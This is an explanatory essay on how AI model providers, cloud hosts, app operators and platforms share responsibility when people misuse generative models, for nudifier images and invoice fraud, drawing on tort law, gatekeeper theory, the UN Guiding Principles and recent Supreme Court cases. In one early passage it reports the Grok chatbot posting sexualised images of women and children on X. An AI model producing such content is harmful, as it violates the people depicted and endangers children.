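# How AI model providers should share responsibility for harm on other companies' platforms

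## The companies between a model and the person harmed

A generative AI model produces text, images, sound, video or computer code in response to a request. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their models to the public through their own chatbots and also sell access to other businesses, which build the models into products such as photo editors, tutoring services and customer-support desks. Some people use these products to hurt others, for example by making sexual pictures of a classmate, writing messages for a fraud or seeking help with a cyberattack. The damage often surfaces on a social network or in a group chat that has no connection with the model. It is unsettled what the model's builder owes the person harmed, partly because so many companies stand between them.

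Researchers call this arrangement an algorithmic supply chain. The model provider is at the upstream end, where it builds a generative AI model and offers it to others. A cloud host often comes next. This is a company, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), that runs models from several providers on its own computers and rents them out. The app operator is downstream of both and builds its own product on a provider's model. The end user uses that product. A distribution platform is a service where people post or send content, such as a social network or a messaging app, whether or not the service itself uses the model. The victim comes last, and usually has no contract with any of these companies and doesn't know which ones were involved.

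In real chains, steps can run in parallel or repeat, and one firm can occupy several layers at once, as Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* describes. That report grew out of an April 2024 workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub. xAI, for example, builds the Grok models and also runs the Grok chatbot. In late 2025 the chatbot was posting sexualised images of women and children directly in replies on X, a network under the same ownership. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses the episode to distinguish a model from its interfaces. X limited the chatbot to paying subscribers on January 9, 2026, but journalists found that free users could still reach the same model through the Grok website and mobile app.

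Long chains also affect what people feel responsible for. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises a 2023 interview study by Widder and Nafus, which found that engineers took responsibility for the component they directly controlled and could overlook harm elsewhere.

### Renting a model and downloading one

Most app operators that use a commercial model reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive answers. The app sends the user's words, any attached file and some of the operator's own instructions. The model runs on the provider's computers or a cloud host's. Because it never leaves those machines, whoever runs them can inspect traffic, refuse a request or cut off a customer.

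Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run the model themselves, so its provider cannot see or stop its use. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and Partnership on AI notes that the original developer has in effect no way to shut down what other people build with it. Sites that host models can remove them, but this has limited effect. After the hosting site Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users moved more than 5,000 of them to a rival, Hugging Face, according to reporting that Ding and colleagues cite.

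Much sexual image abuse relies on open-source models. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counts over 200 "nudifier" services built on them, which turn an ordinary photo of a person into a fake nude. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the forum 4chan, also describes models from hosting sites as an important part of the trade. But *It Takes a Forum* (2026) lists commercial models on the web as well as open ones among the tools in use, and Ding and colleagues found that nudifier sites do not disclose which model they run. So nobody can say with confidence how much of this abuse passes through an API where a provider could have intervened. Even an excellent abuse programme at a provider can miss everything people do with models on their own computers.

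### Terms for the harm and for the evidence

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is any material that depicts the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child, including AI-generated material. Intimate image abuse means making or sharing sexual images of a real person, including AI-generated images, without that person's consent. Ding and colleagues also count threats to make or share such images.

A hash is a short code, computed from a file, that lets companies recognise the file without exchanging it. Some kinds still match after someone resizes or compresses a picture. A signal is any information that helps another company find abuse, such as a hash, an account name, a web address or a pattern of behaviour. Signals are weaker than proof, and *Announcing Lantern* (Litton, 2023) describes them as clues for further investigation. The notice launched a programme through which technology companies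 exchange signals about child abuse.

### Three situations

The simplest case for a provider is when an end user misuses a customer's app that runs on the provider's model, as in the lawsuit over an app said to run on Grok. Each request goes through the provider's API or a cloud host's, and a contract gives the provider or the host some leverage over the app operator.

A provider can do much less about harm that spreads on a platform unconnected to it. If someone makes an image with the model, saves it and posts it to a service that does not use the model, the provider's only chance to intervene was when the image was made. The platform has the image and the complaints, but it has no obligations to the provider and may not know that the provider was involved. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary federal guidelines,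 recognises that such platforms may host a model's outputs and suggests that they share information along the supply chain.

A person may also use several providers in turn. A fraudster may write a script with one model, clone a voice with another and turn to a third if the second provider refuses a request. Each provider sees only part of the work, and that part may look innocent. Some app operators send their traffic through a gateway, a service that sits between one app and many models. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes one that passes an anonymous code for each end user to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A gateway can connect requests that one team's app sends to different providers, but it cannot follow a person who switches to another app.

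These situations can overlap, as when an image is made in a customer's app and ends up on an unconnected platform. They are worth separating because what the provider knows and can do differs so much between them.

### What each company can see and stop

How much a provider can see of its model's use depends heavily on its contracts. Under *Your data*, OpenAI's terms for its API, the company by default keeps logs for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or the protection of others requires it. These logs may contain prompts and responses. Approved customers can have zero data retention, which keeps their content out of the logs and makes them responsible for their users' conduct. OpenAI still scans the images these customers submit, and if it flags one as suspected CSAM, it keeps the image for manual review whatever the customer's settings.

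Providers disagree about how much data they need to keep. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic required business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention, while OpenAI was testing a system that would send it a narrow safety signal while keeping its zero-retention promise.

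When an app operator rents a model through a cloud host, the host may review the traffic instead of the model provider. Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock, the AWS service for renting models. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps the prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and does any reviewing itself, and Anthropic does not receive them. For a model whose terms allow zero retention, such as Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps nothing. AWS also looks for apparent CSAM in images. In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it reserves the right to report this material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for such reports, and to suspend an app operator that breaks the rules or ignores questions.

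The table's entries for the upstream companies are modeled on OpenAI's and AWS's published terms. The columns on payment and complaints are based on each company's place in the chain, not on a count of real cases.

| Company | Prompts | Outputs | Identity | Payment | Spread | Victims' complaints | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider, own API | Yes, up to 30 days by default | Yes, same period | The app operator; a code for each end user if the operator sends one | The operator's bills | No | Rarely | A request, one user's code, the operator's access |
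| Model provider, through a cloud host | No, on Bedrock | No, on Bedrock | Depends on its contract with the host | Through the host | No | Rarely | What the model itself refuses; access, through conditions on the host |
| Provider of an open-weight model | No | No | No | No | No | Rarely | Nothing, once the files are public |
| Cloud host | For some models | For some models | The operator's account | The operator's bills | No | Rarely | A request, the operator's access |
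| App operator | Yes | Yes | The user's account, often email and device | Often | Only inside the app | If the victim knows which app | An upload, an output, a user |
| Distribution platform | No | Once someone posts them | The poster's account | Only for sales on the platform | Yes, on its own service | Yes | A post, known copies of it, an account |
| Encrypted messaging service | No | Only in what users report | The sender's account | Rarely | Very little | Yes, through reports | An account |

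The last row needs some explanation. End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the devices in the conversation can read it. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, tells users in *What is WhatsApp?* that WhatsApp cannot read their messages. But when a participant reports an encrypted conversation on Messenger, Meta receives its recent messages for review, according to Meta's *Report a message or conversation on Messenger*. ProPublica's *How Facebook Undermines Privacy Protections for Its 2 Billion WhatsApp Users* described more than 1,000 contract workers who judged messages that users had flagged, as part of a wider operation that also used unencrypted material.

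Nobody on the list sees everything. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) similarly concludes that each actor in an AI system typically sees and controls only the parts it manages, and that none sees them all together. Child-protection teams faced this problem before generative AI. In one case from the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, Meta was investigating a man who shared abuse material and appeared to be paying for access to children. Meta passed signals to the payments company Block, which then found 18 connected Cash App accounts. The Tech Coalition, the industry body that runs Lantern, says the payments would have been hard to connect to child abuse without the context from Meta. This is plausible, although the Tech Coalition has an interest in reporting successes.

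### One photograph, followed through the chain

Suppose an office worker uploads a colleague's holiday photo to a small photo-editing app and asks it to remove the colleague's clothes. The app's operator rents its image model through a provider's API. The case is invented, but the records in it are of kinds that companies describe in their documents.

When the worker uploads the original photo, the app operator can save it and record the worker's account, email address, device and network address. Whether the operator can link these records later depends on how it built the app. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* urges developers to tie every upload to a user, which would also help in this case, where the victim is an adult. If the worker pays, an app store or card company has a record of the payment.

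The app adds its own instructions to the worker's words and sends everything to the provider, which now has the photo, the full prompt and the key that identifies the app operator as its customer. The provider does not know the worker's name, who the woman in the photo is, or whether she agreed. It may have a safety identifier, a stable code that an app operator attaches to each end user's requests so that the provider can tell users apart without identifying them. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends these codes but does not require them. Without one, the provider can tell which customer's app sent a bad request but not which user made it, and its bluntest remedy is to cut off the whole app.

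Suppose the filters miss the request and the model returns the altered picture. The app operator has a copy if it stores results. Under OpenAI's default terms, the provider keeps the prompt and the picture in its logs for up to 30 days, but it keeps neither under zero retention. If the operator had rented the model through Bedrock, AWS would hold any logs.

The worker saves the picture to a phone and sends it to a group chat on an encrypted messaging service. The service knows which account is sending messages but cannot see the picture. The app operator and the provider do not learn that it was sent.

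Five weeks later somebody in the group shows the colleague the picture, and a friend reports the conversation. If the recent messages forwarded with the report include the picture, the messaging service can see which account sent it and close that account, but it has neither the prompt nor the app's name. The colleague has never heard of the app, so she does not complain to its operator, which may still hold the original photo and the worker's email address. The provider's log expired the week before. Tracing the picture to a person would have meant getting from the picture to the model, then to a log entry, then to the app operator and then to the person, and a different company could have refused or failed at almost every step.

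### Who should act, on what knowledge, and how far

In that story, the provider could have refused the request, the app operator could have barred such edits, and the messaging service could have acted on an earlier report. The U.S. AI Safety Institute likewise says that every company in the chain has steps it can take. It says a model's first developer knows most about the model's design and can reduce risk across many applications at once, but may share responsibility with companies downstream. However, the Institute's guidelines are voluntary, and they list possible steps without establishing which company must act when the others have not.

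A model provider has to work out who should act, on what knowledge, and how far they should go. The knowledge might be an uncertain result from an automated filter, a pattern across thousands of requests, a hash from another company, or a letter from a victim's lawyer. The action might be to refuse one request, block one user, question an app operator, cut off the operator and all its honest users, or warn other companies about a person the provider can identify only by a string of characters.

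## Deciding when a provider should act

Companies were able to prevent other people's wrongdoing long before generative AI existed. An accountant can refuse to sign a dishonest client's accounts, and a clothing brand can press a supplier to treat its workers better. Lawyers, economists and philosophers have developed several tests of responsibility for such companies. Each test can guide a model provider, although the tests sometimes conflict.

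### The cheapest cost avoider

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should keep down the combined cost of accidents and of efforts to prevent them. The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* explains that, in some situations, this means the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply should pay for it. Lawyers call this party the cheapest cost avoider.

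Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, compared the idea with Judge Learned Hand's older test for negligence. Under that test, a company is negligent if it fails to take a precaution and B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. If a $10,000 filter would remove a 1% chance of a $2 million loss, the expected loss is $20,000 and the company should have installed the filter. The Hand test requires a court to work out these numbers. Hirschoff and Calabresi proposed that the court decide only which party was in the best position to compare the costs and act on the result. That party would pay for the harm, even if it had been careful.

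Whether a model provider can prevent abuse most cheaply depends on the kind of abuse. Suppose that 500 photo apps rent the same image model. If each spends $30,000 on a filter against sexual edits of real people, they spend $15 million in total, while the provider might build one filter for all of them for $1 million. In that case, the provider is clearly the cheapest cost avoider. Fake invoices are different because the provider sees only a polite request for payment, while the operator of an invoicing app can check whether a new customer is a real business. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly argues that a broker using a general AI model is probably better placed than the developer to manage the legal risks under securities law, partly because the broker has its own compliance team.

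Looking for the one company that can prevent harm at the lowest cost can go wrong when several companies need to contribute. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), by Jon Kleinberg, Hoda Heidari and a co-author, uses a mathematical model of a provider and an app operator that share revenue and each invest in safety and performance. In the model, a weak safety rule for the operator alone could make the final product less safe than no rule at all, because the provider cut its own effort by more than the operator added. A rule is "weak" if its minimum is no higher than the firms would have reached anyway. Suitable minimums for both firms could improve safety, since each could count on the other to do its part. The co-author explains in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not measure the effects of any existing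 law. The result is a good reason to doubt arrangements that leave everything to the app operator, but it does not show how large the effect would be in practice.

### The power to withhold a service

The law professor Reinier Kraakman studied people who neither commit a wrong nor gain most from it but could still prevent it. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. He had lawyers and accountants in mind. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes his four conditions for imposing it and applies them to internet companies. They fit model providers unevenly:

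1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties cannot deter it. This describes many anonymous users who make sexual images of strangers in other countries.
2. Gatekeepers have too little incentive of their own to step in. Providers want to avoid scandals, but they also earn money from their customers' requests, and victims rarely know which model was involved.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has. A provider can do this only if its model offers something that wrongdoers cannot easily get elsewhere.
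4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost. Nude images are easier to recognise than fraudulent letters.

The condition about alternatives is the most problematic. In a later survey, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, Kraakman (1998) wrote that gatekeeping against deliberate misconduct depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can find someone else to deal with. Over 200 nudifier services already run on open-source models, so a provider that refuses nudification requests may divert much of the abuse instead of ending it. The case for gatekeeping is stronger when an abuse requires abilities that only a few closed models have.

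Kraakman also distinguished between kinds of gatekeeper. A bouncer turns away people who fail a simple check, a chaperone watches and influences a client over a long relationship, and a whistleblower alerts the authorities. A provider can act as a chaperone to a large business customer whose product it knows well. It is usually no more than a bouncer to that product's end users, because it knows them only by an identifying code, if at all.

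Even when the conditions hold, liability can discourage a company from looking for abuse. Kraakman describes research by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen, who pointed out that monitoring helps a firm prevent misconduct but also produces evidence against the firm when misconduct happens anyway. Early internet companies faced a similar problem. Zittrain recounts that in 1991 an American court excused the online service CompuServe because the court believed, wrongly, that CompuServe could not screen what users uploaded. In 1995 another court held a rival, Prodigy, to a stricter standard because it did screen posts, a result that Congress later reversed. One remedy Kraakman discusses is to hold companies liable only if they fail to take reasonable steps to monitor. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that for the most advanced AI, liability after the fact is inadequate on its own and partly perverse,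 because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks. He wants outside experts or government bodies to make sure that developers investigate.

Gatekeeping also has to be better than the alternatives. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if adding it deters wrongdoing more cost-effectively than other arrangements, which is very hard to show. The same doubt applies to AI, since nobody has measured whether penalizing providers would prevent more abuse than putting the same effort into catching abusive users.

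### Causing, contributing and being linked

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) start from a company's connection to the harm. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them that year, but they create no new legal obligations. John Ruggie, who developed them, explained in a letter (Ruggie, 2016) that a company can cause harm, contribute to it, or be linked to it without contributing, and that its responsibility differs in each case.

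A company causes harm when the harm results from its own activities. A provider comes close to this when its own chatbot makes and posts a sexual picture of a real person, as Grok did on X. The provider should then stop the harm and put it right.

A company contributes when it plays a part in harm that someone else causes. The Guiding Principles count omissions as well as actions, so a provider would contribute if it learned that an app was undressing people in photographs and kept supplying the model. It should end its contribution, help repair the damage in proportion to that contribution, and use its leverage, meaning its ability to change another organisation's harmful practices, to reduce any remaining harm. A provider's leverage over an app operator comes mostly from its contract and its control of access to the model.

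A company is directly linked to harm if it did not contribute to the harm but its products are connected to it through a business relationship. This might describe a provider that vets an app operator properly and responds to warnings, but still finds that a few of the app's users have committed fraud. According to Debevoise and Enodo (2017), a law firm and an advisory firm that studied the distinction, such a company should use or seek leverage but need not provide a remedy. Providers therefore have an incentive to describe themselves as only linked to harm when they contributed to it. What a provider knew and how it responded are better evidence of its role than its own description.

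Under the official commentary, a company with weak leverage can increase it by offering the other business help or incentives, or by working with other companies. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after thinking about whom that would hurt. When the relationship is crucial to its own business, it has more reason to try other measures first, but the more severe the abuse, the sooner it needs to see change. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it.

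According to the commentary, a company with very many business partners may be unable to investigate them all, and should then start where the risk of harm is greatest. For a provider with thousands of customers, this would mean looking closely at image editors and companion apps before tools that sort invoices. Small providers have the same responsibility as large ones, although they may use simpler processes.

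### Complicity

A provider can also share moral blame for a wrong, regardless of the easiest way to prevent it. Philosophers call this complicity, and they usually judge it by whether the helper contributed to the wrong, what the helper knew and what the helper intended. Imagine a shopkeeper who sells a crowbar to a burglar. The crowbar is equally useful to the burglar whatever the shopkeeper knows or intends, but our judgment of the shopkeeper would vary. We would judge a shopkeeper who wants the burglary to succeed very harshly, and one who has heard the burglar describe the plan almost as harshly. We would probably not blame a shopkeeper who knows only that some crowbars end up in burglaries.

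Philosophers disagree about whether complicity requires making a difference to the outcome or only knowingly taking part. Under the first view, a shopkeeper who knowingly sells a burglar a crowbar could defend the sale by pointing out that the shop next door also sells them, but that defense doesn't work under the second.

Model providers rarely want their customers to hurt people, so whether they are complicit usually depends on what they know. At launch, a provider knows only that somebody will misuse its model. Once its staff have confirmed that a particular app exists to undress people in photographs, the provider is knowingly helping if it keeps supplying the model. It also earns money from every picture, and the United Nations commentary notes that people may see a company as complicit when it benefits from an abuse. In international criminal law, the usual standard for aiding a crime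 is knowingly giving practical help that has a substantial effect on it, but national courts apply their own rules to AI companies.

It is less clear how hard a provider must look for wrongdoing. *Reluctant Guardians* (2015), an article on the ethics of gatekeeping, points out that accountants, lawyers and bankers exist mainly to sell services, not to detect misconduct. The same is true of model providers. This is a fair reason to limit how much they must search, but it does not excuse ignoring what they have already found.

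### The argument for staying neutral

Many people think that companies that supply general infrastructure should not police their customers at all. Cloudflare, which protects websites from cyberattacks, explained this view in 2022, when more than 20% of the web used its security services. In *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, Prince and Starzak compared those services to a telephone line, which the phone company does not cut off because a customer says something racist, and to a fire department, which puts out fires without asking whether the homeowner is a good person.

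Cloudflare cut off the neo-Nazi site The Daily Stormer in 2017 and the conspiracy forum 8chan in 2019. After both decisions, authoritarian governments made many more requests for it to drop human rights organisations, often quoting the company's own explanations. This experience influenced Prince and Starzak's conclusion that Cloudflare should not have the power to cut sites off from its security services. Yet later in 2022 it blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organised harassment. Starzak explained in *Applying Human Rights Frameworks to our approach to abuse* that all three sites had inspired physical harm, and that neither the police nor companies able to act more precisely had dealt with it effectively.

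The comparison with Cloudflare supports more action by model providers than it may seem to. Cloudflare treats hosting differently from security because a host can remove one page, while a security service can only withdraw its protection and leave the whole site open to attack. A hosted model resembles a web host, because the provider's computers make the content and the provider can refuse a single request. Losing access to a model also doesn't expose the customer to an illegal attack. The analogy does support caution about cutting off a whole app. Cloudflare says, for example, that it would not automatically drop a shopping platform with millions of customers because one of them broke the rules.

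Neutrality also plainly harms people outside the relationship between Cloudflare and its customers. Spamhaus, in *Too big to care?* (2024), complained that criminals had used Cloudflare's legitimate services for years to mask their activities. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and extremism, contrasted Cloudflare's approach with explicit prohibitions at AWS. Both critics have their own priorities. Cloudflare's response still depended on the type of service in the second half of 2025, according to its *Transparency Report*.

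Some defenders of neutrality compare models with tools instead of networks. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), argued that the creator of a model can no more ensure that nobody uses it for harm than the developer of a word processor can. He wanted governments to regulate risky uses instead, and warned that liability would leave only big companies able to build such tools. He is right that nobody can guarantee harmless use, and his comparison works well for open-weight models. It works less well for hosted models, because their providers, unlike a word processor's developer, carry out each customer's instructions on their own computers and so can stop some abuse.

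#### The app operator is closer to the user

Prince and Starzak argue that whoever is nearest to a piece of content can best judge whether it is abusive. App operators often know their users' accounts, payment details and purposes, and they can remove one user without affecting the others. These are good reasons to let a willing operator act first.

A provider should not rely on an operator that ignores warnings or whose business is the abuse itself. A provider may also notice a pattern across several apps that no single operator can see. An operator's responsibility for its decisions does not remove the provider's responsibility for its own. *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay on AI regulation, makes a comparison with drunk driving. The law punishes drivers, but many American states also let victims sue a bar that served someone who was visibly drunk.

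#### Monitoring invades privacy

People use AI tools to discuss illnesses, legal disputes and unpublished work. A provider that searches all of this for abuse will read a lot about innocent people. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2012), a civil-liberties group, argued that users should answer for their own unlawful acts, and that people have more room to express themselves and innovate when internet intermediaries have no duty to police content. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, criticised Kraakman's approach for treating the people gatekeepers oversee mainly as possible wrongdoers and paying little attention to their rights to privacy and free speech.

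A provider can reduce this intrusion by scanning automatically, deleting logs quickly and letting staff read only what a filter has flagged. It can also search more intensively for the most serious harms, as OpenAI does when it scans images for CSAM. But these measures do not remove the intrusion, because recognising fraud in text takes much more context than recognising a known abuse image. A provider has to read more private writing to get that context, and it should need a stronger reason to do so.

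#### A few providers would become private regulators

Van Loo, in *The New Gatekeepers* (2020), describes how governments already require large firms to police their business partners by writing inspection rights into contracts and punishing violations they find. Van Loo thinks this can help regulators that are short of resources, but warns that a badly designed system creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that proposals to restrict access to powerful AI models would concentrate power in the companies that keep full access. Prince and Starzak likewise doubt that Cloudflare has the "political legitimacy" to decide what stays online.

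Providers cannot avoid making rules, because they already decide what their models will refuse to do. They can limit their own power by publishing those rules, telling customers why they acted and letting them appeal. Appeals also protect customers against false accusations. Starzak reports that some complaints to Cloudflare seemed intended to intimidate journalists or disrupt competitors. But an appeal to one company cannot fix a wrongful ban that every other provider copies. Such a ban would do more damage if there were fewer providers, so companies should take particular care before acting on another provider's suspicion alone.

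### Five inputs for a decision

These tests and objections reduce to five inputs. The table is a way of organising a decision and has no legal force.

| Input | Reasons for the provider to act itself | Reasons to leave the first move to others | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Grave, widespread or permanent harm | Minor harm that someone can undo | Guiding Principles; Kraakman |
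| Quality of knowledge | A confirmed case, or a clear pattern tied to one user or app | One filter alert or an unsupported complaint | Complicity |
| Contribution of the model | The output is itself the harmful thing, or the wrongdoer could not easily have made it | The model saved the wrongdoer a little time | Complicity; Guiding Principles |
| Power to stop the harm | The provider can block the activity, and substitutes are poor | Copies are already spreading, or a free model works as well | Calabresi; Kraakman; leverage |
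| Cost to innocent users | Only the wrongdoer loses access | Many honest people lose a service or their privacy | Kraakman; Laidlaw; Cloudflare |

Scoring each row and adding up the scores would be a mistake. Great severity, for example, cannot make up for having no power to stop the harm. A formula modelled on the Hand test better shows how four of the inputs work together. Action is worthwhile when p × r × H > C, where p is the probability that the provider's suspicion is correct, H is the harm at stake, r is the share of that harm the action would prevent, and C is the burden on innocent people. A provider will seldom have exact figures, but the formula explains why it can refuse one request on a modest suspicion and needs much better evidence to close an app with thousands of users. It also explains why a narrow action is often better than a drastic one, even if the drastic one would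 stop slightly more abuse.

The formula omits the model's contribution to the harm. That contribution affects how much blame the provider bears, how much it should spend to prevent a repetition, and whether it owes the victim any help afterwards.

### Where the tests disagree

The sharpest disagreement is about wrongdoers who have alternatives. If a free model can produce the same picture, r is small, and Kraakman's conditions give only a weak reason to force a provider to refuse. But a provider that makes the picture knowing what it is for is still complicit. Providers should refuse known abuse regardless of the alternatives, but the alternatives should be considered before requiring an expensive search for undiscovered abuse.

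Calabresi's approach can also place a burden on a company that has done nothing wrong. If only the provider could detect a type of fraud for a few dollars, it should pay, even if its model added almost nothing to the fraud. Someone concerned only with complicity would find little to blame the provider for. The difference matters most when a provider decides which precautions to build before any harm occurs, and at that stage cost is a better guide than complicity.

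A company worried about complicity also has a reason not to look for harm, because it can then claim that it didn't know. To counter this, the Guiding Principles call for companies to keep checking for harm in their business relationships. Ignorance should not count in a provider's favor if it deliberately avoided learning what a high-risk customer does.

Finally, under the Guiding Principles, harm that nobody can undo deserves special weight, whereas an economist may treat the losses of honest users and the suffering of a victim as amounts to add together. A thousand people who lose a photo filter for an afternoon do not outweigh one child whose abuse images spread permanently. But honest users have rights too, and taking away an app they rely on for work or medical advice is much more serious than taking away a photo filter.

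### An app built to undress photographs

Suppose an app operator uses an image model through a provider's API and describes its product as a fashion preview. The provider's filter flags 300 requests in a week. An investigator finds that the operator has instructed the model to produce realistic nude bodies. The operator also promises in its advertisements to show users "anyone" without clothes.

The harm is severe and often permanent, and some of the people in the photographs may be children. The provider has strong evidence of what is happening, because the instructions, advertisements and flagged requests all support the same conclusion. The model contributes a lot to the harm, since it makes the pictures. The provider can stop contributing at once, and hardly any honest users would lose anything, because the app has no other real purpose.

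The provider should withdraw the model without waiting for the operator to improve, because it makes no sense to ask an operator to police abuse that it sells. The operator may move to an open-weight model within days, so withdrawal may prevent less harm, but that is not a reason to keep supplying the app. If the provider had ignored similar alerts for months, it would have contributed to the harm under the Guiding Principles and should help to repair it. It has a much stronger claim to have been only linked to the harm if it acted on the first good evidence.

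The answer changes somewhat if the operator rents the model through a cloud host. The provider may then have no access to the requests, so it knows less and can do less. The provider should pass what it has learned from the advertisements to the host, which can check the traffic and close the account.

### A writing tool that a few users turn to fraud

Suppose a general writing tool has 200,000 users, and 40 of them use it to write letters that trick people into paying fake invoices. The operator attaches a safety identifier to each user's requests. The provider notices that requests with several of these identifiers keep producing nearly identical letters with different company names and bank details.

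The fraud is serious for the victims, although they may recover some of the money. A single letter is weak evidence of fraud, because honest businesses also send payment reminders and change banks. The pattern across letters is better evidence, but accountants who write for many clients might produce a similar one. The model contributes less than it does in the photo app, because a fraudster could write the letters without it, but it helps the fraudster write many of them in good English.

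Cutting off the whole tool would stop 40 fraudsters and deprive 199,960 other people of it. Even a filter that caught 90% of the fraudsters and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would flag 36 fraudsters and about 2,000 honest users. Fewer than 2% of the flagged people would be fraudsters, so the provider should not automatically block everyone the filter flags.

The operator can check for fraud better than the provider because it can compare the suspicious codes with payment records and sign-up details. The provider should send the operator the codes and a description of the pattern, and meanwhile refuse clearly fraudulent requests. If the operator confirms the fraud, it can remove only the users involved.

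The provider's responsibility grows if the operator ignores several well-supported warnings, because the provider then knows that the fraud continues and that the company closest to the users won't stop it. The provider should then block the users confirmed to be committing fraud itself and put more pressure on the operator. It should still be slow to close the whole tool, because most of the people who would lose access have done nothing wrong.

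## Liability for helping someone else's wrongdoing

Secondary liability is legal responsibility for helping or encouraging someone else's wrongdoing. Victims rely on it when they cannot find the person who hurt them or that person has no money, because the company that supplied the tool can usually pay. But a provider can be morally complicit in an abuse without legally owing the victim anything.

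The most general form of this liability in American law is aiding and abetting. Roughly, people are liable if they know that someone else is committing a wrong and give that person substantial help. It is harder to say what they must know, and whether knowledge is enough without a wish to help. Every large provider knows that some customers misuse its model, and sometimes it knows which ones. Since 2023 the Supreme Court has decided three cases about companies accused of helping wrongdoers among their customers. The companies won all three, though none of the cases involved generative AI.

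### Social networks and a nightclub attack

In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), the family of a man killed by an ISIS member in a Turkish nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. A federal statute lets American victims of international terrorism recover damages from anyone who aids and abets an attack by knowingly giving substantial assistance. The family argued that the companies knew ISIS used their platforms to recruit members and raise money, that their algorithms promoted ISIS posts, and that the companies had done too little to remove those posts.

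The Court rejected the claim unanimously. According to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), it read "aids and abets" to mean "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". In a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), Justice Sonia Sotomayor later explained that the Court ruled this way because the platforms had given ISIS no special treatment and their services were only remotely connected to this attack. The Court left open the possibility that a company could be liable without knowing about a particular crime if its help was pervasive and systemic.

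A provider is in much the same position as Twitter if it serves everyone on the same terms and knows only that some of its users are criminals. The provider in the earlier writing-tool example is in this position before it investigates the invoice fraud. Once it has linked the fraudulent letters to particular safety identifiers, it has much more specific knowledge than the family alleged Twitter had.

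### Gun makers and their distributors

Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they aided dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers for drug cartels. A federal statute bars most lawsuits against gun makers. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) explains that the statute makes an exception if a manufacturer knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and thereby caused the harm. Mexico argued that the exception applied because the manufacturers were accomplices to the dealers' crimes.

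The Court ruled against Mexico unanimously in June 2025. Justice Elena Kagan had little doubt that some illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico had not identified particular sales that the manufacturers had assisted. It accused the whole industry of helping unnamed dealers, and the Court required evidence of equally widespread help. The manufacturers also sold to distributors they did not control, and Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they knew which dealers supplied the cartels. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes Kagan as writing that a manufacturer is "not an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that it fails to keep within the law. According to Howe's *Justices reject Mexico's suit*, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that Mexico was blaming the industry for practices that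 legislatures had declined to prohibit.

App operators may seem like the distributors in this case, since they stand between the provider and the person who does the harm. The comparison works well for open-weight models, which their developers cannot recall. It is much weaker for hosted models, because the provider can stop supplying an operator at any moment, while a gun maker cannot switch off a gun it has already sold.

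### Cox v. Sony

Cox Communications provides internet connections to about 6 million subscribers. Sony and other music companies used MarkMonitor to detect illegal copying of songs and trace it to particular connections. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices of infringement. Cox warned and suspended these subscribers, and its policy allowed it to cut them off for good after 13 notices. Sony pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in this period, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified.

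A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. An appeals court ordered a new calculation of the damages but agreed that Cox had contributed to the infringement by supplying internet service to people it knew were infringing. The Supreme Court reversed that decision on March 25, 2026.

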